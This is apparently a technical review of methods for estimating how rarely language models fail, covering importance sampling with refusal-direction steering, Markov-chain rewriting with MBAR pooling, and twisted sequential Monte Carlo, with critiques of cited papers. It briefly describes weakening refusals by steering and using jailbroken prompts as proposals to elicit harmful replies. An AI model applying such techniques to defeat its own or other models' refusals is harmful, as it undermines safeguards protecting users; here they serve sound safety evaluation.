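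$$\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, q_\phi) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{\pi(c)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[h(x,c)\ln q_\phi(x \mid c)\big]$$

The unknown $\pi(c)$ is the same for every $\phi$, so it doesn't affect which settings are best for a given prompt. The remaining expectation is over the target model's rare failures, but importance sampling can estimate that too. Angell and colleagues generate pilot replies with random settings, judge them, and give each combination of settings the score

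$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(x_i)\,h(x_i,c)\ln q_\phi(x_i \mid c)$$

where the weights correct for the random settings. The lowest score wins. A combination does well if it gives high probability to the failures that the pilot found, especially those with large weights. Testing another combination takes one pass over the stored replies and no new sampling.

They ran this search on 10% of the 313 harmful requests and used the winning proposal for all of them. If the score simply pools the pilot replies, it gives more weight to requests that fail often, because the weighted failures for each request add up in proportion to its $\pi(c)$. A request with a failure probability of 10% would influence the choice 1,000 times as much as one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the chosen settings might suit the rare failures poorly.

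Yang and colleagues object that the method depends on examples of the failure, which may be rare. This objection seems only partly true for harmful requests, because the averages that define the refusal direction can be computed from prompts alone, and the steered copies produce plenty of failures for the pilot. The need for examples is a bigger problem for failures that no known direction makes more common.

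### The accuracy tests

Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 weighted samples for each harmful request on all five models and compared the results with their counts from 10,000 direct samples. Most estimates were close to the counts. As the sample size grew, the weighted estimates approached these counts faster than estimates from direct sampling did. The researchers identified considerably more requests with a non-zero failure probability using 500 weighted samples per request than using 1,000 direct samples.

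The paper claims a 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples, and Angell and colleagues give the example of estimating a probability of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 direct samples have only a 5% chance of containing any failures. However, the factors of 10 and 20 seem to be ratios of sample sizes, 10,000 to 1,000 and 10,000 to 500, not of measured variances. The real reduction at $10^{-4}$ could be larger or smaller, because the reference counts are unreliable there. Comparison with these counts can show that the weighted estimates are roughly right, but not how precise they are.

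The size of the advantage also depends on how the comparison treats estimates of zero. Angell and colleagues raise every estimate below $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-6}$ and measure error as the logarithm of the ratio to the reference value. When failures are rare, small direct samples usually give an estimate of zero. If the reference value is 1 in 10,000, that estimate counts as 100 times too low, but it would count as 1,000 times too low if the floor were $10^{-7}$.

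Angell and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy and hallucination, using prompts that don't ask for anything harmful. A sycophantic reply tells users what they want to hear, and a hallucinated one invents facts, such as the mating habits of the fictional Pacific Tree Octopus. For each trait, they put 20 leading questions to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. To find a steering vector, they instructed the model to show the trait and compared its internal activity with that during ordinary replies. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each test reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and a reply counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50.

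Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. The gain in accuracy was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions. This is expected, because a good proposal produces many failures however rare they are under the target model.

Angell and colleagues also tested whether the search for settings was worthwhile by comparing the chosen proposal with others at various steering strengths, using 500 samples per request. The chosen proposal had the lowest mean squared error on every model. That measure mostly reflects the common failures, so the result supports the search in general but shows little about its value for the rarest ones. For example, estimating 0.11 for a true probability of 0.1 adds $10^{-4}$ to the squared error, but estimating 1 in 1,000 for a true 1 in 10,000 adds less than $10^{-6}$, even though the estimate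 is ten times too high.

### Unequal weights in long replies

Even if every reply from the copy is a failure, the estimate can be poor because a few replies have most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this loss. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the standard formula, which is $N$ times the squared mean of the weights divided by the mean of their squares. For a failure probability, harmless replies should count as zero, so

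$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\,h(x_i,c)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(w(x_i)\,h(x_i,c)\big)^2}$$

With direct sampling, all the weights are 1 and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of failures. An $N_{\text{eff}}$ of 7 therefore means the estimate appears about as precise as one from counting seven failures with direct sampling.

The weight is a product over tokens, so small differences accumulate. Suppose the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, which corresponds to differences of about 10%. If the tokens are independent, the variances add up, and over 500 tokens the log of the weight has a variance of $500 \times 0.1^2 = 5$. A sum of so many terms is roughly normal. For a normally distributed log-weight with variance $\sigma^2$,

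$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} \approx \frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-\sigma^2}$$

This comes to $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, so 1,000 failing replies have an effective sample size of about 7. The 13 or so replies with the largest weights would have half of the total weight.

If generation switches back to the target model after 20 tokens, the variance of the log-weight is only 0.2, and 1,000 failing replies have an effective sample size of about 820. The relative error of the estimate falls from 38% to 1.5%. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which real tokens aren't. It also ignores a drawback of switching early. The target model writes everything after the 20th token, so if the choice that determines whether a reply fails comes later, the proposal may fail barely more often than the target.

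Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that estimating the probability of a rare event takes roughly $e^{D}$ samples, where $D = \mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, q)$ is the divergence between the ideal proposal $q^*$ and the proposal used, $q$. The cross-entropy method tries to minimise this same divergence. The exponent is uncertain by about the typical spread of the log-weights. With direct sampling, $q = p$ and every failing completion is $1/\pi(c)$ times as likely under $q^*$ as under $p$, so $D = \ln(1/\pi(c))$ and the formula gives the usual $1/\pi(c)$ samples.

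For the normally distributed log-weights above, $D$ is half their variance. At 500 tokens, $D$ is 2.5, which corresponds to about 12 samples. At 2,000 tokens, $D$ is 10 and the required number is about 22,000, give or take a factor of almost 90. A calculation based on the variance of the weights would give 485 million samples just to reduce the relative error to 100%. Extremely rare, enormous weights make this variance so large, and most runs would be accurate without including any of them. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore consider variance a poor guide to the sample size needed for good performance.

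*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the approximate threshold with an exact condition. The condition concerns the ratio of a failure's probability under $q^*$ to its probability under the proposal, where the failure is drawn at random from the target model. As failures get rarer, the estimate's relative error shrinks to zero if and only if this ratio becomes negligible compared with the number of samples. For direct sampling, this means the expected number of failures must grow without limit.

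They also prove that the proposal's failure rate is at least $e^{-D}$, so a proposal close to the ideal one must fail fairly often. But a proposal can fail on nearly every reply and still be far from ideal, because it may produce the wrong failures.

### Failures that the copy hardly ever writes

In the two-branch example, the target model agrees with probability 0.001. Half of its agreements lead to a failure, compared with 1 in 100,000 of its refusals. Suppose the tester's proposal agrees 80% of the time, and the target model then generates the rest of the reply. The table compares sampling from this proposal with direct sampling for a run of 500 replies.

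| Estimate | Variance of one draw | Relative error with 500 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 198% |
| Proposal, true value | $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 62% |
| Proposal, as calculated from a typical run | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5.5% |

The proposal reduces the variance about tenfold, but the variance calculated from a typical run would imply a reduction of more than 1,300-fold. Such a run contains about 400 agreements, of which 200 fail, and 100 refusals, none of which fail. Every failure has the same weight, 0.00125, so the calculated variance is tiny. As with the 98% proposal, nearly all of the true variance comes from refusals that fail, and only one run in 1,000 includes one.

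The typical run passes the usual checks. Its effective sample size is 200, the highest possible for 200 failures. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest watching the largest weight's average share of the total, with 1% as a possible threshold, and here the share is 0.5%. They acknowledge that this check can fail, and their counterexample has the same structure as this case, with half of the target's probability on a single outcome that the proposal almost never draws. They also prove that the estimated variance will fall below any chosen tolerance at a sample size that doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. Their bound on that sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem is more a conceptual objection than a practical one.

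*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) also criticises the effective sample size, arguing that the usual formula rests on so many approximations that it is hard to regard it as even a reasonable estimate of what it is supposed to measure. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) points out that weight-based versions ignore where the samples lie. Estimating the variance directly doesn't solve the problem either, because according to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), this is usually harder than estimating the original quantity.

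In this example, the missing failures hardly matter, because they make up only 2% of $\pi(c)$. Now suppose that the target model agrees with probability 1 in 100 billion and everything else stays the same. Agreements contribute $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to $\pi(c)$, while refusals contribute about $10^{-5}$. A typical run still contains 200 failing agreements and no failing refusals, so the tester reports $5 \times 10^{-12}$ with a relative error of 5.5%. The true value is two million times higher. Here $e^{D}$ is about 500,000, so the theory correctly implies that 500 samples are far too few. But the tester can't calculate $D$ without knowing about the failures missing from the sample.

 

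Angell and colleagues' estimate for one request to Phi-4 was also $5 \times 10^{-12}$. Nothing indicates that it is wrong in this way, but it is far too low to check by counting. Even if 10,000 direct samples contained no failures, the upper bound would be 60 million times higher than the estimate. The weighted samples do give a lower bound. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that can't be negative exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, so a tester can be 95% confident that $\pi(c)$ is at least a twentieth of the estimate. A safety claim needs an upper bound, but the weighted samples don't give one, because the copy may have missed a more common kind of failure.

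### Missed failures in real models

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) found this kind of error in a code-writing model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code and estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. One method they tested chooses its proposal by cross-entropy, as Angell and colleagues do, but builds the candidates by comparing the token probabilities of an earlier and a later version of the model and exaggerating the difference in the direction that makes failures more common.

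The method worked well on short expressions, where each failure takes a single form, with a median error of a factor of 1.19 across 29 targets. On 12 targets that required whole function bodies, which can be insecure in several ways, its estimates averaged about half the direct counts.

The largest errors occurred where the exaggerated model rarely wrote the programs that made up the target's failures. For one target, none of the 21 failures in the direct sample matched a program in the exaggerated model's sample. The cross-entropy estimate was about 60 times too low, and its 95% interval ran only from 1% to 2.6% of the direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling existing replies, so it couldn't account for programs missing from them. Where at least 90% of the target's failures had a match, the method's estimates were within a factor of 1.6 of the direct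 count.

Reichherzer and colleagues didn't use activation steering in these proposals, and they note that steering with mixing and switching might cover failures that their proposals missed. Their test is still more demanding in one respect, because they counted at least five direct failures for every target. The missed failures had probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, so this problem isn't limited to estimates in the trillionths.

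Yang and colleagues try to control the problem while building the proposal. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, uses gradient-based training to change the copy's weights instead of steering its activations. Each round draws replies from the current copy, then adjusts it to raise a surrogate score, a smooth quantity that tends to increase as failures become more likely. Each round also penalises the copy for moving too far from the target model, and the penalty gets stronger when the effective sample size drops.

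The surrogate can be broader than the failure. If the failure is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, the surrogate could reward any delete command. Attempts without the necessary permissions would waste some samples, but if the surrogate left out one way of deleting data, the sample could miss failures of that kind. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights can't be used to certify that the copy covers failures nobody has seen.

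They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$. When the event was the appearance of a particular token, with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were usually accurate to within a factor of about 16. This is good evidence that importance sampling can work at probabilities far below those Angell and colleagues could check, at least for events with a simple definition and a good surrogate.

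### Closed models, reasoning and conversations

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights because steering changes the model's internal activity. They suggest looking for proposals that need only the output logits and the ability to supply the beginning of a reply, but they don't test any. Reichherzer and colleagues' approach comes close because it uses only token probabilities. But it needs the full probabilities from two versions of the model, so an outside tester could use it only if the developer disclosed them.

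The tests also covered only models that answer without a separate chain of reasoning. For reasoning models, Angell and colleagues propose an untested extension that treats the reasoning and the answer as one long completion. The judge may be given only the answer, but the weight must include every reasoning token. With the spread of 0.1 per token from the earlier example, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would give the log-weight a variance of 50, and a single reply would probably carry most of the weight in any sample of practical size. Steering only the first few tokens would keep the weights more equal, but it might have little effect on an answer thousands of tokens later.

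The same is true of their proposal for conversations with several turns, in which a simulated user responds to each of the model's replies. The same simulator writes the user's messages for both the original and the steered model, so its probabilities cancel and the weight is the product of the ratios for the model's turns. The weights would become more unequal with every steered turn, and the estimate would apply to conversations with the simulator, which may behave differently from real users.

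## Markov chains that rewrite a completion

A steered copy of the model fails often, but its probability of writing each completion differs from the target model's, so importance weights have to correct for the difference. Dorman and colleagues instead use only the target model to write completions. Their method starts from an ordinary completion and repeatedly has the model rewrite the ending. It keeps every rewrite that raises a severity score and some of those that lower it. The completions form a Markov chain, in which each depends only on the one before it. Wu and Hilton's MHIS also uses a Markov chain, but over prompts.

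### Tilting the distribution

Let $\phi(x)$ be a severity score for the whole completion. The chain samples from a tilted distribution, which multiplies the probability of each completion by a factor that depends on its score:

$$p_\lambda(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}\big]$$

(These $\lambda$ and $\phi$ are unrelated to the steering strength and settings in the previous section.) The normalising constant $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. When $\lambda = 0$, the distribution is the same as the target model's. A negative $\lambda$ shifts probability towards completions with high scores, and a positive $\lambda$ shifts it towards those with low scores. Completions with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so among equally severe replies, those most likely under the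 target model remain the most likely.

Suppose, for example, that scores run from 0 to 6, each score is ten times rarer than the one below it, and only a 6 counts as a failure. The failure probability is then about 9 in 10 million. At $\lambda = -\ln 10$, or about −2.3, the tilt multiplies the probability by ten for each point of the score. All seven scores become equally common, so one sample in seven is a failure.

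The model can't sample from this distribution token by token, because the score is defined only for a finished reply. The correct probability for each token would depend on the average of $e^{-\lambda\phi}$ over all continuations, which is as hard to compute as the continuation failure probability $V$. The Markov chain avoids this calculation by scoring only finished replies.

### One step of the chain

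The technique is called transition path sampling, and physicists originally designed it for the trajectories of dynamical systems. For a completion $x$ of $T$ tokens, one step goes as follows:

1. Choose a cut point $\tau$ at random from 1 to $T$.
2. Keep the first $\tau$ tokens and let the target model write a new ending of the same length as the old one.
3. Compute the score of the new completion, $x'$.
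4. Accept $x'$ with probability $\min\big(1, e^{-\lambda[\phi(x') - \phi(x)]}\big)$. Otherwise stay at $x$.
5. Record the current completion as a sample, even if it is the same as the last one.

The acceptance probability comes from the Metropolis–Hastings rule. If $g(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of suggesting $x'$ from $x$, the rule accepts with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p_\lambda(x' \mid c)\,g(x \mid x')}{p_\lambda(x \mid c)\,g(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

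Write $s$ for the tokens that stay, $y$ for the old ending and $y'$ for the new one. The chance of choosing this cut is $1/T$, and the model then writes $y'$ with probability $p(y' \mid c, s)$. The same cut leads back from $x'$ to $x$, so the ratio is

$$\frac{p(s \mid c)\,p(y' \mid c,s)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(x')}}{p(s \mid c)\,p(y \mid c,s)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}} \cdot \frac{\frac{1}{T}\,p(y \mid c,s)}{\frac{1}{T}\,p(y' \mid c,s)} = e^{-\lambda[\phi(x') - \phi(x)]}$$

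$Z(\lambda)$ appears in both tilted probabilities, so it cancels. The model's own probabilities also cancel because each new ending is sampled from the model, so the acceptance probability depends only on the two scores. At $\lambda = -1$, a rewrite that lowers the score from 8 to 6 is accepted with probability $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, while one that raises the score is always accepted.

Dorman and colleagues gave a small example in a conference talk, using a score for reading difficulty. The current text was "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling", with a score of 2.26. The model's proposal replaced "dazzling" with "cloudy", which would have lowered the score to 0.91. The acceptance probability was 0.87, which implies $\lambda = -0.1$. The random number drawn was 0.94, so the chain kept the current text.

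The chance of choosing a particular cut is one over the reply's length. Real replies vary in length, so the ratio also includes the old length divided by the new one. Without this factor, the chain would visit long replies too often, in proportion to their length.

The algorithm as printed always keeps at least the first token, so a chain can never change it. This probably made no difference in the experiment, where the prompt broke off after "rhinoc" and the first token was presumably almost always "eros". It would matter for a harmful request if the first token determines whether the completion is a refusal, because a chain that began with a refusal would then produce only refusals. Allowing a cut before the first token fixes this without changing the acceptance rule.

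*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses similar moves to make a model's output obey a grammar. Its chain starts from a text that obeys the grammar and targets the model's distribution restricted to such texts. If the condition were being a failure instead of obeying the grammar, the target would be the ideal proposal $q^*$. A tester who has one failure could therefore start the chain there and collect others, but couldn't estimate $\pi(c)$ from them, because the acceptance rule cancels the target's normalising constant, which is $\pi(c)$.

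### From several chains to one probability

The tilted samples have the same gap, because the importance weight of a completion drawn from $p_\lambda$ is $p/p_\lambda = Z(\lambda)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$, and the chain doesn't supply $Z(\lambda)$.

Comparing the tilted samples with direct samples gives $Z$. In the example with seven scores, 90% of direct samples have a score of 0, compared with one seventh of tilted samples. The tilt factor for a score of 0 is 1, so the drop comes entirely from dividing by $Z$, which must be $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$. Each failure then has a weight of $6.3 \times 10^{-6}$. Failures are one seventh of the tilted samples, so the estimate is $6.3 \times 10^{-6} / 7 = 9 \times 10^{-7}$, the correct probability.

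This works only if both samples contain some of the same scores. With a stronger tilt, the chain may produce no scores that occur among the direct samples. The tester then needs chains at intermediate values of $\lambda$, so that the scores from each overlap with those from the next. Combining samples from several such distributions is called umbrella sampling.

Suppose there are $N_k$ samples at each of $K$ values $\lambda_k$, and $N$ in total. The simplest way to see how to combine them comes from Shirts (2017), in *Reweighting from the mixture distribution*. Put all the samples in one pot and treat them as draws from a single proposal, the mixture

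$$q(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{N_k}{N}\,p_{\lambda_k}(x \mid c)$$

Every term contains $p(x \mid c)$, so it cancels in the ratio $p/q$. Writing $Z_k$ for $Z(\lambda_k)$, the estimate is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{h(x_n,c)}{\sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\,e^{-\lambda_k\phi(x_n)}/Z_k}$$

The formula ignores which chain produced a sample. It also never uses the model's token probabilities, only the score and the judge's verdict.

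The constants come from the same pot. Each $Z_j$ is an average of $e^{-\lambda_j\phi}$ over the target model's distribution, so the mixture can estimate it too:

$$Z_j = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{e^{-\lambda_j\phi(x_n)}}{\sum_k N_k\,e^{-\lambda_k\phi(x_n)}/Z_k}$$

Every constant $Z_k$ appears on the right-hand side of every equation, so the tester has to solve for all of them together. One method is to guess the values, compute the right-hand sides, use the results as the next guess, and repeat until the values converge. Shirts points out that the equations still hold if all the constants are multiplied by the same number, so one constant has to be set in advance. If the pooled samples include direct samples, the tester can set $Z(0)$, which is exactly 1.

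The joint solution connects each distribution to its neighbours, which avoids a problem with estimating each $Z_j$ separately by averaging $e^{-\lambda_j\phi}$ over the direct samples. For a strong tilt, that average depends mostly on high scores that the direct samples don't contain.

Shirts and Chodera (2008), in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states*, introduced this estimator for physics and chemistry as the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR). They tested it on a strand of DNA held under 16 different forces. Combining all 16 recordings made the error bars more than ten times smaller in the region that one recording had sampled poorly. Sixteen times as much data would normally shrink them only fourfold, so much of the gain came from data at forces where that region was common.

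For large samples, MBAR reportedly has the lowest variance of any known estimator for such data, if the samples are uncorrelated. Successive completions in a Markov chain are strongly correlated, so this guarantee doesn't strictly apply to text, although the estimates still converge to the right answer.

Dorman and colleagues print the mixture weights as $1/N_k$ instead of $N_k/N$, which looks like a misprint. Their definition requires the weights to sum to one, and the printed weights generally don't. They would also give the smallest samples the most influence. With 200,000 direct completions and 360,000 from a chain, the chain should get 1.8 times the weight of direct sampling, but the printed formula reverses that ratio. Shirts and Chodera, whom they cite for the choice, weight by $N_k$, as does *Enhanced sampling methods for molecular dynamics simulations* (2022), a review of the physics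 methods. The misprint probably didn't affect the results, because Dorman and colleagues used a standard software package and their formula for overlap weights by $N_k$. But anyone who pooled the samples and used the printed formula would get a biased estimate.

### Twenty tilts of a children's story

The experiment used TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The prompt had 16 tokens: "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc". All completions were 100 tokens long, and the sampling temperature was 1.

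The first score was the automated readability index, an estimate of how old a reader must be to follow a text:

$$4.71 \times \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43$$

A score of 1 corresponds to ages five to six, and 14 to a university student, so a very high score is a kind of failure for a model meant to write for small children. Dorman and colleagues capped the score at 15, partly because the chains were slow to move away from completions with extreme scores.

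The second score was the log-probability of the completion. Tilting by this score turns $p$ into a multiple of $p^{1-\lambda}$. This resembles changing the temperature, but it acts on whole completions instead of single tokens.

For each score, one set of chains went through ten increasingly negative values of $\lambda$ and another through ten increasingly positive ones, to reach both ends of the distribution. Each chain took 40,000 steps at one value before moving to the next. With this gradual change, called annealing, the chain starts at each new value with a completion that is already fairly typical for that value. The reported totals imply ten chains in each direction and about 8 million completions.

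A random cut leaves half the completion to rewrite on average, so a step generates 50 new tokens instead of 100. The chains and the 200,000 direct samples for the pot together used about 420 million tokens per score. Direct sampling, the baseline, produced 4.2 million completions with the same number of tokens.

Dorman and colleagues filtered out unreliable samples in two ways. They discarded the first 10% of each chain's samples, which might still reflect where the chain started. They then dropped every value of $\lambda$ at which the Gelman–Rubin statistic reached 1.1. This statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and approaches 1 when the chains agree. About 7 million completions remained. Dorman and colleagues also checked that neighbouring distributions overlapped enough, requiring a probability of at least 0.03 that a sample from one could have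 come from the other.

### How far into the tail

Direct sampling left many of the extreme score ranges empty, even with 4.2 million samples. The combined chains estimated probabilities orders of magnitude below 1 in 4 million, and their estimates for readability covered scores well beyond the range of the training stories.

In their talk, Dorman and colleagues reported estimates as low as $10^{-14}$ from about a million samples, and claimed a 100-million-fold improvement over direct sampling. This factor seems to come from dividing $10^{14}$, the number of direct samples needed to expect a single case, by a million. It isn't a comparison of measured errors. The published estimates used 8 million completions, for which the same division gives a factor of about 10 million.

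The confidence intervals are better evidence. Dorman and colleagues repeated the whole calculation on 100 sets of chains drawn at random from the existing ones, and took the range containing 96% of the results. In the tails, these intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates than the Wilson intervals from direct sampling. Where direct sampling had found nothing, the researchers had to assume a probability to calculate a relative width. One of the two values they tried was the chains' estimate, so that version of the comparison assumes that the chains were right.

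Like the resampled intervals of Reichherzer and colleagues, these can't account for kinds of text that none of the chains reached. The Gelman–Rubin statistic can't reveal such an omission either, since chains that all miss the same region can agree perfectly.

Dorman and colleagues also checked for bias from chains that were too short by comparing the final estimates with those from only the first half of the steps at each $\lambda$. Most estimates changed little, but in parts of the tail the change was nearly as large as the final estimate. They conclude that these tail estimates could still change substantially but are probably of the right order of magnitude.

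That conclusion seems a little optimistic. A change as large as the final estimate can mean that the first half of the run gave either twice the final value or almost nothing. In the second case, doubling the run may have raised the estimate far more than tenfold, and another doubling might raise it again. The changes were also about as large as the half-widths of the confidence intervals, or slightly smaller, so the intervals understate the total error. More chains would narrow the intervals without removing this bias, so Dorman and colleagues recommend longer chains.

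They repeated the comparison on four other story prompts with widely varying readability. For three of the prompts, the chains reached further than direct sampling at both ends of the distribution, and for the fourth they did so at only one end. The fourth prompt may have needed different $\lambda$ values, but choosing them by hand would be impractical for hundreds of prompts.

### Trurururu

The method also produces the rare texts themselves. Dorman and colleagues generated another 2.1 million completions to study these texts more closely. One completion with a very high readability score gives the rhinoceros "a friend named Trurururu", whose name then grows until the syllable "ru" fills most of the text.

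The formula treats such a name as one very long word, so it rates the text as very hard to read. Nothing like it occurs in the training stories, yet the model gave many of these repetitive texts a high probability. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model resorts to repetition when the text is unlike its training data. They propose counting repeated tokens as an easily computed warning sign, since a program can count them while the text is still being written, whereas the readability index needs several complete sentences.

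The example also shows that a chain can raise its score without producing the kind of text the score was meant to capture. Someone asking how often the model writes difficult prose probably had long sentences and rare words in mind. Similarly, a chain that raises a count of dangerous-sounding words might end up with a list of those words instead of usable instructions. The estimate of $\pi(c)$ would remain valid in principle, because the judge still determines what counts as a failure, but most of the computation would have gone to harmless text.

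Chains also got stuck on repetitive texts. At $\lambda = -1$, if a completion scores 15 and a typical rewrite scores 3, the acceptance probability is about 6 in a million, so only small changes near the end are likely to be accepted. *QUEST* (2024), which uses the same kind of chain to find good translations, also found that the accepted changes were mostly at the end of the sentence.

A random cut seldom falls before the early tokens, and when it does, the rewrite discards nearly everything that made the completion extreme. This is a serious weakness if an early choice determines whether a reply is harmful.

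Dorman and colleagues suggest two remedies that they didn't test. One is a model that can fill a gap in the middle of a text, which would let the chain change an early passage and keep the rest. The other is parallel tempering, in which chains at different values of $\lambda$ occasionally exchange completions. A swap between chains $i$ and $j$ has an acceptance probability of

$$\min\big(1, e^{(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)[\phi(x_i) - \phi(x_j)]}\big)$$

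so a stuck chain can pass its text to a more weakly tilted one and continue from an ordinary completion.

### Safety tests on larger models

The basic method needs no access to the model's weights or token probabilities unless the score is itself a log-probability, so Dorman and colleagues say that outside researchers could apply it through a standard commercial interface. But each step requires the model to continue its own partial reply, which some interfaces don't allow. Pasting the partial reply into the user's message doesn't help, because it changes the prompt and therefore the distribution. Hidden reasoning is also a problem, since the tester can't cut or restore text that the provider doesn't show.

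A yes-or-no judge also makes a poor severity score. Suppose that $\phi$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and that $\pi(c)$ is one in a million. A chain that starts from a harmless reply may take around a million steps to find its first failure, even at $\lambda = -14$, where failures make up 55% of the tilted distribution. The chain accepts every harmless rewrite, and the score doesn't distinguish the ones closer to failure, so the search is no better guided than direct sampling. A harmfulness grade with five levels, like the one Angell and colleagues used, would help only if some replies fall between refusal and failure.

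The chain can instead favor completions that score higher on a graded proxy, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe content. The judge then only has to classify the stored samples, which saves money if it is an expensive model. As with Yang and colleagues' surrogate, a proxy that is too narrow can make the sample miss some failures, in this case those that contain none of the listed words.

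Testers could speed up the chain by having something other than the target model write the new endings. Dorman and colleagues list a jailbroken version of the prompt, a smaller model and a model trained to produce extreme scores, and in their talk they added steering. With $g$ now standing for the distribution that writes the ending, the model's probabilities no longer cancel, and the acceptance ratio for a fixed length becomes

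$$e^{-\lambda[\phi(x') - \phi(x)]}\,\frac{p(y' \mid c,s)\,g(y \mid c,s)}{p(y \mid c,s)\,g(y' \mid c,s)}$$

A small model could then write each proposed ending token by token, and the large target model would need only one pass over the result to compute $p$. The tester would need access to the target model's token probabilities, and the chain would reject nearly every proposal if the two models differed too much. Methods that work on a population of unfinished replies also use prefixes, but they don't require waiting for a long chain to converge.

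All of this evidence comes from one very small model and two scores unrelated to safety. Dorman and colleagues list a safety measure on a larger model as future work. The amount of computation could be a problem. They used 420 million tokens for one prompt and one score, enough for 2.1 million direct replies of 200 tokens each, whereas Angell and colleagues used 1,000 weighted replies per request. But Dorman and colleagues were mapping a whole distribution, down to probabilities far below one in a million. A tester who wants a single probability could presumably use fewer steps, though their experiment doesn't show how many.

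## Sequential Monte Carlo on partly written completions

A Markov chain that rewrites one completion at a time can take a very long time to reach a different kind of text. Yang and colleagues tested Dorman and colleagues' method on events whose probabilities they had verified independently, and found that it never produced the events rarer than about $10^{-5}$. Sequential Monte Carlo instead grows many completions in parallel. As they grow, it copies the prefixes that look most likely to end in failure, drops others, and tracks how much this inflates the number of failures.

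A twist function estimates how likely a prefix is to end in failure. The idea is older than language models, and *SIXO* (2022) credits Whiteley and Lee with introducing "twisted particle filters". Zhao and colleagues showed how to learn twist functions for a language model when only the finished text can be scored.

### Weighting and copying unfinished replies

A twist function $\psi$ assigns a positive number to every prefix. Ideally, this number is proportional to the continuation failure probability $V$. With $N$ replies of $T$ tokens each, the algorithm runs as follows:

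1. Start with $N$ empty replies, and set $\psi = 1$ for the empty prefix.
2. Extend each prefix $s$ by a token $v$ drawn from a proposal $q$, which can be the target model itself.
3. Give each reply the weight
$$w_t = \frac{p(v \mid c,s)}{q(v \mid c,s)} \cdot \frac{\psi(sv)}{\psi(s)}$$
At the last token, use the judge's verdict, 0 or 1, in place of $\psi(sv)$.
4. Record the average weight, $\bar w_t$.
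5. Unless the replies are finished, draw $N$ of them with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and return to step 2.
6. Multiply the averages: $\hat\pi = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \bar w_t$.

If the target model generates the tokens, the weight is the factor by which the newest token changed the twist. A reply with twice the average weight gets two copies on average.

Zhao and colleagues also use the twist to choose tokens, with the proposal $q(v \mid c,s) \propto p(v \mid c,s)\,\psi(sv)$. This proposal minimises the variance of the weight at each step, and with $\psi = V$ it is the ideal proposal $q^*$. It requires the twist's value for every token in the vocabulary, so they design the twist network to compute all of these values at once. The program can also copy less often by waiting until the effective sample size drops and multiplying each reply's weights together between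 rounds of copying.

### An unbiased product with a biased logarithm

The product is unbiased even if the twist is poor. To see why, let $s_1, \dots, s_N$ be the prefixes after copying at step $t$, and consider

$$M_t = \Big(\prod_{u=1}^{t}\bar w_u\Big)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{V(s_i)}{\psi(s_i)}$$

Before the first token, $M_0 = \pi(c)$, because $V$ of the empty prefix is $\pi(c)$ and its twist is 1. Each further step leaves the expected value of $M$ unchanged. After copying in proportion to the weights, the expected average of $V/\psi$ is $\sum w_t V/\psi$ divided by $\sum w_t$, and multiplying by $\bar w_t$ cancels that denominator. Each reply then contributes $\frac{p}{q} \cdot V(sv)/\psi(s)$. Averaged over tokens drawn from $q$, this is $\sum_v p(v \mid c,s)\,V(sv)/\psi(s)$, which equals $V(s)/\psi(s)$, the reply's contribution before the step. At the end, $V$ and the final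 twist both equal the judge's verdict, so $M$ equals the estimate $\hat\pi$, whose expected value is therefore $\pi(c)$.

The argument requires the twist to stay fixed during the run and to be positive for every prefix that can still fail. The proposal must also be able to produce every failing completion. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on rare events in general, notes that multiplying an intermediate twist by a constant leaves the estimate unchanged. The constant cancels because it appears in the numerator of one weight and the denominator of the next.

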